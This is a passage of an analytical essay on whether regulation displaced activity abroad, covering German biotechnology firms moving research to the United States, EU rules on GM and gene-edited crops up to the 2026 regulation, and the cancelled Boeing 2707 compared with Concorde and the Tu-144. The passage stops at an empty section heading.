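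BASF, another chemical company, built a research centre in Worcester, Massachusetts. BASF's venture director, Peter Moesta, later told a conference, which Leff covered for the trade publication BioWorld, that "the nasty situation" in German public opinion had pushed the company out. He also blamed the 1990 Act. But BASF had settled on the eastern United States in the autumn of 1988 and signed a contract for the site in February 1989, before the Act was passed. When the centre opened in 1994, BioWorld wrongly reported that BASF had chosen Worcester in 1990, after the Act was passed.

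Bayer, the third of the large chemical and drug companies, announced biotechnology laboratories in West Haven, Connecticut, and Berkeley, California, where it had already owned Cutter Laboratories since the 1970s. Bain, in *New Biotech Lab To Give BASF U.S. Presence*, described an "exodus" of German companies and noted that Hoechst's nearly finished plant had stood idle since 1987. Hoechst decided in 1988 to place its future biotechnology investments outside Germany to avoid delays and bad publicity, but it later completed the Frankfurt plant.

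In 1992 the governing parties' majority on the Bundestag's research committee stated as fact, in the committee's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht*, that industry was moving genetic research and production abroad and that German scientists were increasingly following. The committee gave no figures for either claim.

The displacement rate is unknown because nobody has estimated how much research German companies would otherwise have done at home. BASF's centre cost more than $95 million and opened with 155 new employees, all recruited locally. Its president, Robert Kamen, said at the opening that the company's biotechnology group in Germany "still prospers". The centre may have replaced an expansion in Germany, but it did not replace the existing laboratory. Companies also shifted some investment to more conservative regions within Germany rather than abroad.

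### Regulation and the rival explanations

| Year | In Germany | German companies in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Guidelines bind only publicly funded research | Hoechst agrees to fund the MGH department |
| 1985 | Greens enter Hesse's government and hold up Hoechst's permits | |
| 1988 | Hoechst's plant stands idle | Hoechst decides to invest abroad; BASF chooses the eastern US |
| 1989 | Court stops construction in Frankfurt | BASF buys its site |
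| 1990 | Genetic Engineering Act | BASF starts building |
| 1993–1994 | Parliament loosens the Act; Hoechst gets its permit | BASF opens its centre |
| 1995 | Government launches a biotechnology contest | Hoechst buys an American drug company |

The ruling and the Act came too late to have caused decisions that companies made in 1988, but the political conflict could have. A laboratory takes years to build and operates for decades, so a company choosing a site considers the rules it expects as well as those in force, and in 1988 nobody knew what German law would be. American stem cell research similarly fell behind before the 2001 policy took effect. However, uncertainty does not explain Hoechst's 1981 agreement, which it made when German rules placed almost no legal limits on companies.

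Conditions in Germany and the attractions of the United States both shaped BASF's search for a laboratory site. The company first considered Strasbourg, just across the French border, then the Netherlands and Japan, all beyond the reach of German law. It preferred the United States partly because a research laboratory would strengthen its position there; America was its second-largest market, with annual sales of $5.6 billion. It then compared American regions, but not Germany, on six criteria, ranking regulation first and science second. BASF chose Greater Boston for its basic research and hired Kamen from a biotechnology company in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

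Companies' private statements to the government also differed from their public complaints. In November 1990, representatives of Bayer and Hoechst told the research minister that they welcomed the legal certainty of the new Act and could manage the paperwork. They had little reason to understate their troubles to a minister who wanted to help them. Two of the industry experts consulted by the Bundestag in 1992 also saw no need to amend the Act at that point. According to a survey that von Schwerin and colleagues describe, molecular biologists at one large company even suspected their managers of using public hostility as a pretext for abandoning research that would not soon be profitable, but this was only a suspicion at a single company. The 1990 statements are better evidence, but they concern only the Act. Companies could have welcomed a clear law even if several years without one had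 already led them to invest elsewhere.

The same conditions affected companies differently. *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) studied six companies that made up 80% of Germany's research-intensive drug industry. Hoechst, Bayer and BASF also sold chemicals and consumer goods, so managers who doubted biotechnology could argue for safer investments. Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim concentrated on drugs and regarded biotechnology as necessary. They had more success with it, although they were smaller. Weber argues that moving research abroad also harmed the diversified companies, because it separated their biotechnologists from the people who developed and marketed drugs. With only six companies, other differences between them could explain the results. Still, if regulation alone had made biotechnology unworkable in Germany, the two Boehringers should have struggled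 as well.

American science is the most convincing rival explanation, and the only one that fits the 1981 agreement well. The historian Arthur Daemmrich, in a collection published by AICGS (2011), a research institute on Germany, argues that American companies led the field because they had moved first and would remain very hard to overtake. Other contributors mention Germany's shortage of skilled managers and its weak entrepreneurial tradition. A lack of venture capital may help explain why Germany had few start-ups, but not why Hoechst or BASF built abroad, since both could pay for laboratories from their own revenue. Venture capital matters indirectly, because American investors had financed many of the young companies the Germans wanted to work with.

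Patent law seems to have mattered less to the choice of location, since a German company could apply for American patents on work done in Frankfurt. American law did make agreements like Hoechst's more attractive from 1980, when it became easier for universities and hospitals to own and license patents on federally funded research.

Hoechst's behaviour after 1993 suggests that the size of the American market drew it to the United States. In 1995, after the Act had been loosened and its insulin plant approved, Hoechst bought Marion Merrell Dow of Kansas City for $7.1 billion. Its chairman, Jürgen Dormann, named the American sales network, contacts with regulators and access to biotechnology research as attractions (The Spokesman-Review). Hoechst later set up a genomics centre with the American company Ariad, as Craig reported. *Shareholder value, management culture and production regimes*,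 a study of Hoechst, Bayer and BASF since the mid-1990s, concludes that large drug companies may be withdrawing their research from Germany over the long run because American institutions suit them better.

The best evidence that the problem was specifically German is the Bundestag committee's observation that no large foreign company had yet invested in genetic engineering in Germany, while some had in France, Belgium and the Netherlands. The appeal of American universities and customers cannot explain this difference, because it applied equally to all four countries. Germany's genetic engineering rules might explain it, but the committee also listed German wages, taxes and environmental rules, and its majority was arguing for a looser law.

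Political hostility and legal uncertainty probably determined where companies put a few important facilities in the late 1980s, but American science and the American market would have drawn a good deal of German investment anyway.

### Recovery after 1993

In 1995 the federal government launched BioRegio, a contest in which regions competed for biotechnology funding. The government wanted to make Germany Europe's leader in commercial biotechnology. Munich, the Rhineland and the area around Heidelberg won, and Jena in eastern Germany received a smaller award. Projects in the winning regions could get federal money for five years if private investors put up at least half the investment, so the government largely relied on those investors to pick projects (*Vitalisation of Industry*).

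A German biotechnology sector emerged in the mid-1990s (Lange 2009), and many of its companies went on to develop drugs. It is hard to tell how much of this came from looser rules, because the amendment and BioRegio arrived within two years of each other, and total public funding for biotechnology reached about 1.5 billion marks between 1997 and 2001, roughly ten times the contest's direct awards. The contest may have had little effect. Regions that entered attracted more new companies than those that did not, but they may have entered because they already had strong research. The winners did no better than the other entrants.

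By 2011 Germany had 552 companies devoted mainly to biotechnology, with about 16,300 employees (*Dt. Biotechnologie Report 2012* (2012)). They averaged only 30 employees each, too small to replace a Hoechst or a Bayer. *Biotechnology in Germany*, a government-backed promotional publication by Research in Germany, reports about 1,000 companies and revenue of more than €11 billion for 2024, though it may count companies differently. It also ranks Germany first in Europe for biotechnology patent applications in 2023–2025, with more than 2,400, and fourth in the world on a broader measure. Germany therefore had more applications than Britain or Switzerland, but the ranking does not adjust for population, and Switzerland has only about a ninth as many people as Germany.

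The recovery did not extend to every use of the technology. BASF, for example, later moved its plant research to the United States because of European resistance to genetically modified crops.

Insulin production, however, stayed in Frankfurt and grew. Hoechst's successor Aventis got approval for another plant in December 2000 and had it ready to operate in February 2002 (Pharmaceutical Technology). The plant made about 1,700 kg a year of insulin glargine, a modified, long-acting insulin. In October 2022 the state authority allowed the current owner, the French company Sanofi, to raise capacity for this insulin to 7,350 kg, ten months after Sanofi applied (Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt's *Genehmigung* (2022)). Two years later Sanofi announced that it would build a further plant on the site for €1.3 billion and open it by 2029. About 4,000 of its 6,600 employees there already worked directly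 or indirectly on insulin, according to CHEManager's *Sanofi investiert in hochmoderne Insulinproduktionsanlage in Frankfurt* (2024).

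## European restrictions on genetically modified crops

European opposition to genetic engineering weakened for medicines such as insulin but not for food. A *genetically modified* (GM) crop is one whose DNA scientists have changed in the laboratory. Most commercial GM crops are *transgenic*, meaning they carry a gene from a species they could not breed with. The gene usually lets the plant survive a weedkiller or make a substance that kills insects.

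Europe was an early leader in genetically modified (GM) crops. In the early 1990s, Belgium, France, Britain, Canada and the United States accounted for nearly 95% of the transgenic crops released, according to WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. By 2002, farmers worldwide were planting 58.7 million hectares of GM crops, but the EU had only small areas, mainly 25,000 hectares of insect-resistant maize in Spain, according to *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004).

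### How the rules changed

A company needs permission from a national authority to test a GM crop in a European field, and EU approval to sell it. In October 1998 the EU stopped approving new GM crops for sale. Ministers from five countries, including France and Italy, agreed in June 1999 to suspend all applications until a stricter law on safety, labelling and traceability was in place. People called this halt the *de facto moratorium* because no law imposed it. Field trials remained legal throughout.

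The stricter rules took effect between 2002 and 2004. They require the European Food Safety Authority to assess each crop, the European Commission to decide after consulting the member states, and sellers to label GM food. The moratorium ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved imports of a GM sweetcorn from the Swiss company Syngenta. The EU has since approved dozens of GM crops for import, but hardly any for cultivation. An insect-resistant maize approved in 1998 is still the only GM crop that European farmers grow commercially, almost all of it in Spain.

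From 2015 a member state could also forbid its farmers to grow an approved crop for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy. Seventeen countries opted out that year, as did Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia. The opt-outs ended little production because most of these places were not growing GM crops.

By then biologists could edit genes, most often with CRISPR, a tool that dates from 2012. Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen point and need not add a gene from another species. Plant breeders had long used radiation or chemicals to produce many random mutations, and EU law exempted those plants from its GM rules. According to Leopoldina's *The Legal Framework*, French farming and environmental groups challenged a French rule that extended the exemption to herbicide-resistant plants made by gene editing. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice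 ruled that the newer methods were not exempt, so even a plant with a single deliberate change needed full GM authorisation.

The Commission concluded in 2021 that the law did not suit edited plants. One difficulty was enforcement, since laboratories cannot tell some edited plants from plants with the same natural mutation. After further study and negotiation, the EU adopted the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) on 17 June 2026. The regulation divides edited plants into two categories.

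Category 1 is for plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. An edit may replace or insert up to 20 DNA letters, or delete any number, with at most three such changes in any stretch of DNA that codes for a protein. Breeders may also insert longer sequences if these come from plants that the crop could be bred with and do not disrupt the crop's own genes in new ways. A plant may have at most 20 changes for each copy of its genome, so bread wheat, which has six copies, may have 120. The law excludes from category 1 any plant edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide, however small the edit. All edited plants outside category 1 are in category 2.

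| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before trials or sale | Authorities check that the plant meets the criteria | Risk assessment and authorisation |
| GM label | On seeds and other planting material only | On seeds, food and feed |
| National bans on cultivation | Not under GM law | Allowed |
| Organic farming | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Transgenic crops, the subject of the original dispute, stay under the old rules. The law also excludes animals and microorganisms, and Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) list this among its remaining limitations in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*. The law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission, which must first write the detailed procedures. Until then, edited plants remain subject to the rules that the court confirmed in 2018.

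### Field trials and cancelled projects

Developers filed 254 requests for new field trials in the EU in 1998, 61 in 2001 and an estimated 33 in 2002, according to a Nature Biotechnology article reposted as GMWatch's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*. The fall from 1998 to 2001 was 76%, which CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* rounds to about 80%. Requests fell even though the moratorium did not prohibit trials. A field trial is a step towards an application to sell, and few companies will pay for one if they expect no decision on the application.

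Over the same years, Nature Biotechnology reported, American developers filed between 900 and 1,100 trial notifications annually. The two series are not directly comparable, because the United States required a new notification every year, while a European one covered 2.6 years on average. At that average, the 254 European requests of 1998 represent about 660 years of trials, and the 61 of 2001 about 160. If all the missing European trials had moved to the United States, annual American notifications would have risen by about 500, but they varied by at most 200. This rough calculation suggests that most of the lost European trials did not move to the United States, though some may have gone to China or South America, where numbers were rising.

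Many field trials could not usefully have moved abroad. A trial in Minnesota is a poor guide for farmers who need to know how a sugar beet performs in northern France. Lheureux and Menrad found that maize, oilseed rape, sugar beet and potatoes made up 75% of the crops tested between 1991 and 2001. Companies had a large American market to serve instead for maize, but Europe was one of the main markets for sugar beet.

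European policy accounts for only part of the change. Trials of crops with altered nutrients or industrial uses became less common in the United States too, which suggests that those crops had technical and commercial problems. The difference between Europe and the United States is clearer for plants that produce medicines. European scientists evidently kept working on these plants but seldom tested them outdoors. Such plants were the aim of 11% of European laboratory projects on GM plants, but developers notified only 16 trials of them in a decade. American authorities issued 198 permits between 1991 and mid-2002, and most of the trials took place after 1999.

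In early 2002, researchers working for the Commission sent questionnaires to European organisations active in plant biotechnology and interviewed some of them. In the previous four years, 39% of all respondents and 61% of private companies had cancelled GM research projects, according to a Commission press release reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* (2003). Companies regularly abandon research projects, however, and the survey has no baseline, such as the share of American companies that did so in the same four years. It also counts a respondent who cancelled one project out of 20 the same as one who closed a whole department.

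About 22% of respondents named legal uncertainty as their main reason for cancelling. Others cited public hostility or doubts about future sales, which would have deterred investment even if approvals had continued. The effects of the moratorium are hard to separate from those of public hostility, since ministers stopped approving GM crops partly because voters disliked the crops.

The researchers expected trials to surge once the new legislation was in place, but any recovery was temporary. *Field trials of NGT plants* (2026), by Testbiotech, a German group critical of genetic engineering, reports that developers now submit very few applications for transgenic trials. Trials of gene-edited plants have not made up the difference, with only about 100 in Europe, including Britain, since 2016. Lheureux and Menrad had warned in 2004 that small companies which gave up the field would probably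 not return, and that Europe might lack the expertise to use a more favourable law when one came. The decades since are consistent with that warning, but companies had little reason to return anyway because cultivation was still so restricted.

### Patents

Patent data cover a longer period than the survey and include research that never reaches a field. WIPO calculated plant biotechnology's share of all patent filings from the United States and from European countries between 1970 and 2016. The two shares rose roughly in parallel until 1997, when the American share pulled ahead. From 1998, European filings in plant biotechnology grew no faster than European filings overall.

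Although this resembles a difference-in-differences comparison, WIPO says it is difficult to establish conclusively that the moratorium caused the gap. The divergence began a year before approvals stopped, although companies could already see opposition growing. American farmers had also started planting GM soybeans and maize on a large scale in 1996, which gave American companies a new reason to patent and would have widened the gap whatever Europe did. Any research that moved from Europe to the United States would have widened it further by both reducing European patenting and increasing American patenting.

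WIPO also cites a US Department of Agriculture study, which reported that many European companies had moved research abroad, particularly to the United States. Many others had stayed but switched from crops to medicines or biofuels, while universities and public institutes continued research in basic plant genetics. The companies that switched reduced crop research in Europe without increasing it elsewhere, so part of the European loss was not displacement.

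Some European companies may not have wanted to compete in GM crops. Graff and Zilberman, whom WIPO cites, argue that Europe's agrochemical companies were strong in chemistry and had an interest in keeping out rivals' engineered seeds. Insect-resistant plants, for example, reduce demand for insecticide. If they are right, the restriction protected part of the industry that it might have been expected to drive abroad.

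### Syngenta and BASF

Syngenta announced in the summer of 2004 that it would end its GM research in Britain, weeks after the EU had ended the moratorium by approving the company's sweetcorn. It moved the remaining work from Jealott's Hill, in Berkshire, to North Carolina, cutting about 130 British jobs. Monsanto and Bayer had already cut back their GM work in Britain. Jealott's Hill remained one of Syngenta's main centres for pesticide research.

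The timing suggests that a legal route to approval was not enough. A predecessor of Syngenta began selling purée from GM tomatoes in British supermarkets in 1996, but the shops withdrew it in 1999 as customers turned against GM food. Corporate restructuring also played a part. Syngenta was formed in 2000 from the agricultural businesses of Novartis and AstraZeneca, and inherited several biotechnology laboratories. Before leaving Berkshire, it had closed a laboratory in San Diego, which European hostility is unlikely to explain, and concentrated research in North Carolina. The merged company would probably have closed some laboratories anyway, and European conditions made Jealott's Hill an easy choice.

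In January 2012 BASF said it would concentrate its work on GM crops in the Americas and Asia because most European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept them. It moved the headquarters of its subsidiary BASF Plant Science from Limburgerhof, Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina, and closed smaller sites in Gatersleben, Germany, and Svalöv, Sweden. It planned to cut 140 plant biotechnology jobs in Europe over two years.

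In 2010 the EU approved cultivation of BASF's Amflora potato, which produced starch for paper and glue, more than 13 years after the first application. Farmers planted very little of it, and an EU court annulled the approval in 2013. BASF had once put drug research in Massachusetts partly to avoid German politics, but in 2012 it faced obstacles across Europe, including resistance from customers.

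The 140 jobs do not measure how much research moved, because BASF also stopped developing crops intended only for European farmers, including a blight-resistant potato. It did not move those projects to North Carolina, where they had no market. Work on crops for American farmers, such as maize and soybeans, could continue near its customers, and some of it might have moved there even without European opposition.

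BASF kept its research in Ghent and Berlin. Scientists in Ghent looked for genes that raise crop yields, and those in Berlin analysed the chemicals that plants produce. Both groups could supply results to a company that sold its seeds elsewhere, and neither depended on persuading European farmers to plant anything. The parts of plant research furthest from the restricted activity therefore proved the least likely to leave. Ghent also had many specialists, since researchers there had helped to invent plant genetic engineering in the 1980s. BASF later expanded in the city by buying seed and research operations that competition authorities had required Bayer to sell when it took over Monsanto.

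After the 2018 ruling on gene editing, HZPC, the largest Dutch trader in seed potatoes, said it was moving CRISPR research outside the EU, and the German breeder KWS planned to shift part of its research to the United States, according to Resource, the magazine of Wageningen University. A vegetable breeder said it would not use CRISPR in its varieties. The first two plans could move research abroad and the third would reduce the use of CRISPR, but all three were statements of intent from companies that wanted the law changed.

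### Imported soy, land and emissions

European livestock routinely eat imported GM crops. The EU imports more than 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, chiefly from Brazil, Argentina and the United States, according to Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim (2022), quoted in Farming Portal's *GMOs could shrink Europe's climate footprint, study suggests*. Most of it is genetically modified, because farmers in those three countries grow little non-GM soy. The EU requires a label on GM feed but not on the meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate it.

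Most of these imports are not production that the restrictions pushed abroad. Europe was already buying large amounts of soy before anyone sold a GM variety. Soybeans grow best in warmer summers than much of Europe has, and European countries have imported them duty-free since the 1960s. European farmers had the same reasons not to grow soy in 2010 as in 1990.

Romania is an exception because its farmers were already growing GM soybeans and had to stop when the country joined the EU in 2007. The area under soybeans fell from nearly 200,000 hectares in 2006 to about 50,000 in 2008, and imports made up the difference. Romania also had a severe drought in 2007 and changed its farm subsidies on joining, so the GM ban cannot account for the whole drop. Over the following decade, the area largely recovered with conventional varieties, helped by new subsidies.

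European farmers kept growing maize, oilseed rape and sugar beet from conventional seed. The EU had restricted a way of breeding plants, and buyers could get nearly the same product without it. Europe gave up the extra yield that GM varieties would have provided. If Europeans eat as much as before, farmers elsewhere must grow most of that missing amount, possibly by clearing forest.

Kovak and colleagues estimated how much more Europe would harvest if its farmers adopted existing GM crops, and how much land and carbon the larger harvest would save elsewhere. They put the reduction at 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, or 7.5% of the EU's agricultural emissions. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Environmental Case for Genetically Engineered Crops* compares this to the emissions of the EU's most polluting power plant. In a statement from the University of Bonn (2022), the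 researchers say that higher European yields could replace some imports and so help to preserve the Amazon rainforest. Future GM crops might reduce emissions further.

The estimate depends heavily on the yield gain. An earlier review by Klümper and Qaim, which WIPO cites, found that GM crops had raised yields by 22% on average. But the gains are largest for cotton and in warm, poor countries, where pests are common and farmers have few other ways to control them. European farmers' gains would probably be well below the average, because they grow little cotton, can afford pesticides, and have cold winters that kill many insects.

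Higher yields also do not always spare land. If a new seed makes soybeans more profitable, farmers in Brazil may clear more forest to plant them. A study summarised by Inf'OGM, a French website critical of GM crops, found that countries which adopted the crops used more fertiliser and irrigation, planted more crops per year and brought poorer land into use. Emissions per hectare rose by more than yields did. Insecticide use fell at first, then rose again as resistant or different pests appeared. This evidence comes from countries where farmland could still expand, and Europe has less room for that. Extra European output would also lower world prices, which would discourage farmers elsewhere from clearing land. The direction of Kovak and colleagues' estimate is therefore plausible, but its size is much less certain.

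Some critics reject the comparison itself. Brunel University's *Genetically modified crops aren't a solution to climate change* argues for farming that stores carbon naturally and puts less pressure on the environment, and warns that without labels nobody could trace harm to a GM crop. It addresses which kind of agriculture Europe should have, and does not dispute that other countries will produce more food when Europe produces less.

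How much imports undermine the restriction depends on which harm it is meant to prevent. It still protects wild plants near European fields from any spread of modified genes, because the imported soy grows in South America. But it only helps keep heavy herbicide use in Argentina and Brazil. It also does little for people who think GM food is unsafe to eat, since animals raised for European consumers eat GM soy anyway.

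The 2026 law will not change the soy trade soon, because herbicide-tolerant crops cannot qualify for category 1 and transgenic crops are outside the law. According to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), the law will reduce dependence on imports. Breeders could use gene editing to adapt soybeans to cooler European summers, which might replace some imports in the long run.

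### When import rules discourage cultivation abroad

European rules can also reduce cultivation in other countries, which is negative displacement. An exporter that grows a GM crop the EU has not approved must keep it apart from everything it ships to Europe, in separate silos, trucks and ships. If that is too expensive or too risky, the exporter may not grow the crop at all.

European restrictions did not stop farmers in the Americas from growing GM soybeans and maize. The EU approved the main GM soybean for import in 1996, before the moratorium, so South American farmers could plant it without losing European customers. American maize exporters lost most of their European sales after 1998, because the EU had not approved several of the varieties mixed into their shipments. American farmers still planted more GM maize, since most of their harvest went to livestock and industry at home.

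Wheat was different, because people eat it directly and the United States exported about half of its crop. In 2002 Monsanto, then the leading GM seed company, applied for approval in the United States and Canada for a wheat it had developed to tolerate its herbicide Roundup. Millers in Europe and Japan said they would not buy it. The Canadian Wheat Board, which held a monopoly over exports from western Canada, opposed the crop because it feared that customers would refuse the whole Canadian harvest rather than risk having GM wheat mixed in. Monsanto shelved the wheat in May 2004.

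The company instead emphasised that the area planted with spring wheat in North America had shrunk by about a quarter since 1997 and that other crops offered better returns. Both explanations can be true, since a smaller market gave the company less reason to fight with exporters. Still, farmers' organisations that had welcomed GM maize and soybeans opposed or hesitated over GM wheat, and the main difference was the export trade. The EU was only partly responsible, because Japan was at least as important a customer, and European millers were responding to consumers who would have avoided GM bread under any law.

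A later case in Argentina confirmed how much an important customer can influence cultivation. In 2020 the Argentine government approved a drought-tolerant GM wheat on condition that Brazil, the main buyer of the country's wheat, allow imports. Brazil agreed to accept the flour in 2021, and Argentina let farmers sell the crop in 2022. Until then there had been no commercial GM wheat in the nearly two decades since Monsanto's withdrawal.

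Many people argue that Europe has influenced African policy on GM crops, but this is harder to prove. During a food shortage in 2002, Zambia refused American maize because it was genetically modified, even when donors offered to mill it so that nobody could plant the grain. Officials cited health risks and feared that GM maize would spread to local fields and endanger agricultural exports to Europe. In *Starved for Science* (2008), the political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued that European governments and campaign groups had encouraged African countries, through aid and advice as well as trade, to copy Europe's precautionary laws.

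Trade alone is a weak explanation for African policy on GM crops. African countries export little of the maize they grow, and Europe mostly buys their coffee, cocoa, flowers and vegetables, which had hardly any GM varieties. In 2005, the economists Anderson and Jackson simulated the adoption of GM crops in sub-Saharan Africa and found that European import barriers would reduce the benefits only slightly. African governments had less to lose than they or their advisers believed, but fear of losing the European market may still have shaped their policies.

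African policies also varied more than one would expect from a common European influence. South Africa has grown GM maize since the late 1990s despite extensive trade with Europe. Burkina Faso adopted insect-resistant cotton in 2008 and gave it up in 2016 because the fibres were too short, not because of European rules. Kenya banned GM imports in 2012 after a French study claimed that GM maize caused tumours in rats, so the European influence there came from fear of a scientific claim rather than pressure from European customers. The journal retracted the study a year later, but Kenya kept the ban until 2022, when a drought made food scarce. Opponents then challenged its removal in court.

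An article reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project argues that the EU's 2018 ruling on gene-edited crops also raises the cost of plant breeding outside the EU, because breeders in countries that export there must consider whether it will accept an edited crop. That deterrent should weaken from July 2028 for category 1 plants, which exporters will be able to sell in the EU without a GM authorisation once the EU has confirmed their status. The deterrent will remain for herbicide-tolerant plants.

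## The cancelled American supersonic airliner, Concorde and the Tu-144

In the 1960s, there were three rival programmes to build a *supersonic transport* (SST), an airliner that flies faster than sound. Britain and France worked together on Concorde, the Soviet Union developed the Tupolev Tu-144, and the US government paid Boeing to develop a larger and faster aircraft, the 2707. Congress ended the American funding in 1971. Supporters of the 2707 predicted that foreign manufacturers would take over the market. The foreign programmes continued, but no airline outside the countries that built them bought a Concorde or a Tu-144.

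| | Boeing 2707 | Concorde | Tu-144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising speed | About 2,900 km/h (planned) | 2,180 km/h | 2,500 km/h |
| Reservations or options | 122 | 78 | None from foreign airlines |
| First flight | Never flew | March 1969 | December 1968 |
| Aircraft built | None | 20 | 17 |
| Passenger service | None | 1976–2003 | 1977–1978 |

### The Boeing 2707

President Kennedy announced the American programme in June 1963, the day after Pan Am, the leading American overseas airline, said it had taken options on six Concordes. Boeing won the design competition at the end of 1966 with a titanium aircraft that would carry about 300 passengers at 2.7 times the speed of sound. Two prototypes were to cost $1.6 billion, of which the government would pay $1.3 billion, according to *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*, part of a study for Congress from about 1980. Royalties would repay the government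 once Boeing had sold 300 aircraft.

Airlines reserved 122 of the American supersonic airliners, but these reservations were weak evidence of demand because the deposits totaled only about $81 million, or some $660,000 per aircraft. The expected price was nearly $40 million each, according to *Invention & Technology*'s *Going Nowhere Fast*, and Congress later refunded most of the deposits.

Boeing had won the design competition with wings that swung outward for take-off and folded back for supersonic flight. The mechanism was heavy, and the aircraft's estimated weight rose from 500,000 pounds in 1966 to 675,000 a year later. The extra weight meant less range or fewer passengers, so in 1968 Boeing switched to a fixed wing. Bell (1974), in *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, argues that choosing an unproven design contributed to the programme's defeat. The redesign also postponed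 the next large request for money until 1970, when the opposition was much stronger.

Some of that opposition was about cost. More than a dozen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman on the right to John Kenneth Galbraith on the left, criticised the project. Senator William Proxmire, its leading opponent in Congress, asked why Boeing did not borrow from banks if the investment was as safe as officials said.

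Noise was another objection. An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people below hear as a bang called a sonic boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Agency (now Administration, FAA) and the Air Force flew supersonic fighters over Oklahoma City for six months to see whether residents would get used to the booms. About 4,900 people claimed damages, according to *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer, 1999). The share who said they could live with the booms fell from 90% after three months to 73% after six, although these booms were weaker than an SST's and never came at night. After further tests, officials concluded that the 2707 could not fly at supersonic speed over land. Boeing believed it could still sell 500 for ocean routes, compared with 1,200 without the restriction.

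The most alarming objection was that exhaust from supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In early 1971 the atmospheric scientist James McDonald told Congress that water vapour from 500 aircraft could cause 10,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. New research overturned the water vapour theory within months, but another scientist, Harold Johnston, then calculated that nitrogen oxides from the engines could destroy up to half of the ozone over the country. By about 1980, *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* called the environmental fears overblown.

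Cancelling the 2707 would have prevented ozone loss only if other countries did not build large fleets, because the loss, unlike sonic booms, would have been global. Some politicians concluded that America should build the aircraft itself. Bell, who surveyed members of Congress in 1974, found that James McClure of Idaho had reluctantly supported the 2707 because he expected foreign manufacturers to do little about environmental problems.

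### The votes and the predictions

On 3 December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 to remove the year's $290 million for the programme. A compromise kept the programme going until the end of March 1971. The House rejected further funding by 217 to 203 on 18 March, and the Senate rejected it by 51 to 46 six days later. In May the House tried to revive the programme, but Boeing's chairman said a restart would require another $500 million to $1 billion, and the Senate refused by 58 to 37.

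Boeing could still have used private money, but the 747, its new wide-body airliner, had already brought it close to bankruptcy, and no bank offered financing. After the March vote, the news agency NZPA-Reuter relayed an American television report that Japanese industry had offered $1 billion for the whole project. Officials in Tokyo denied the report, and no sale followed.

Supporters of the American SST had long warned about foreign competition. In 1962 Najeeb Halaby, then head of the FAA, told Kennedy that without an SST the United States could lose its lead in airliners, along with exports and jobs. In 1971 unions and manufacturers bought newspaper advertisements with a picture of the Tu-144. Senator Howard Cannon of Nevada thought nobody could stop supersonic airliners and that the only question was who would build them. The office that ran the American programme forecast that America's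 share of the jet airliner market outside the communist countries would fall by 15 percentage points, to 69%, if Europe succeeded with Concorde and a family of subsonic airliners.

### What happened to Concorde and the Tu-144

After the 2707 was cancelled, an airline that wanted a supersonic aircraft could buy only Concorde or the Tu-144. Concorde's makers held options for 78 aircraft (Goebel, 2025, *The Rise & Fall Of The SST*). But on 31 January 1973 two large American airlines, Pan Am and TWA, gave up their options, and most other airlines soon did the same. Of the airlines that had reserved a 2707, only the British and French national airlines bought Concorde.

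Britain and France built 20 Concordes, including prototypes and test aircraft, of which 14 entered service. British Airways and Air France, both state-owned, bought nine for $80 million each and received the other five for almost nothing. The nine sales brought in $720 million, but most of this was one part of a state paying another.

In 1965 Concorde's expected development cost was $400 million. By 1977 the British government put it at $3.25 billion, plus $850 million for production and operating losses, which Britain and France shared. Goebel cites a more recent estimate of £1.1 billion in 1976 money, about half as much, and notes that nobody has published full accounts. On either figure, the two governments recovered little of what they spent.

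Concorde began passenger flights in January 1976, from London to Bahrain and from Paris to Rio de Janeiro. It later made money on some routes, but only if one ignores development costs. A crash near Paris in July 2000 killed 113 people and grounded the fleet until November 2001. By then air travel was in a slump. Air France retired its Concordes in May 2003, and British Airways made its last commercial flight that October.

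The Tu-144 flew before Concorde but was much less successful. In June 1973 one broke up during a display at the Paris Air Show, killing its crew of six and eight people on the ground. The Soviet airline Aeroflot first used the aircraft for mail and freight, then began carrying passengers between Moscow and Alma-Ata, in Kazakhstan, in November 1977. The cabin was cramped and noisy. After a newer version caught fire on a test flight in May 1978, Aeroflot ended the passenger service. Goebel counts 102 passenger flights, but other histories count 55 and give 102 as the total including freight.

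### Fuel, range and noise

Concorde used 3.5 times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. The 747's engines had a wide fan at the front that blew most of the air around the engine core, which saved fuel and reduced noise. A fan that wide would cause too much drag at twice the speed of sound, so Concorde had slim engines. Taking off also required afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust and are very loud. Concorde usually had about 100 seats, so each passenger had to cover a larger share of the fixed costs.

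Concorde's range was about 6,600 km, enough to fly from London to New York but not to cross the Pacific. Pan Am calculated that a Concorde flying from San Francisco to Tokyo would have to refuel in Honolulu and on Wake Island. A 747 could fly the route nonstop and arrive sooner, with more room for passengers. Concorde's makers considered a version with longer range and a quieter take-off, but it would still have used far more fuel than a subsonic airliner, and they never built it.

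Pan Am and TWA, Concorde's main customers, withdrew more than eight months before the oil crisis of October 1973, so rising fuel prices do not explain their loss. Goebel calls those prices Concorde's worst problem, and they did increase operating losses and end any hope of new orders. Even with cheaper fuel, airlines could only have filled a small fleet. In its first years of service, Concorde flew about 70% full across the North Atlantic but slightly under 50% across all its routes.

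### How much American policy contributed

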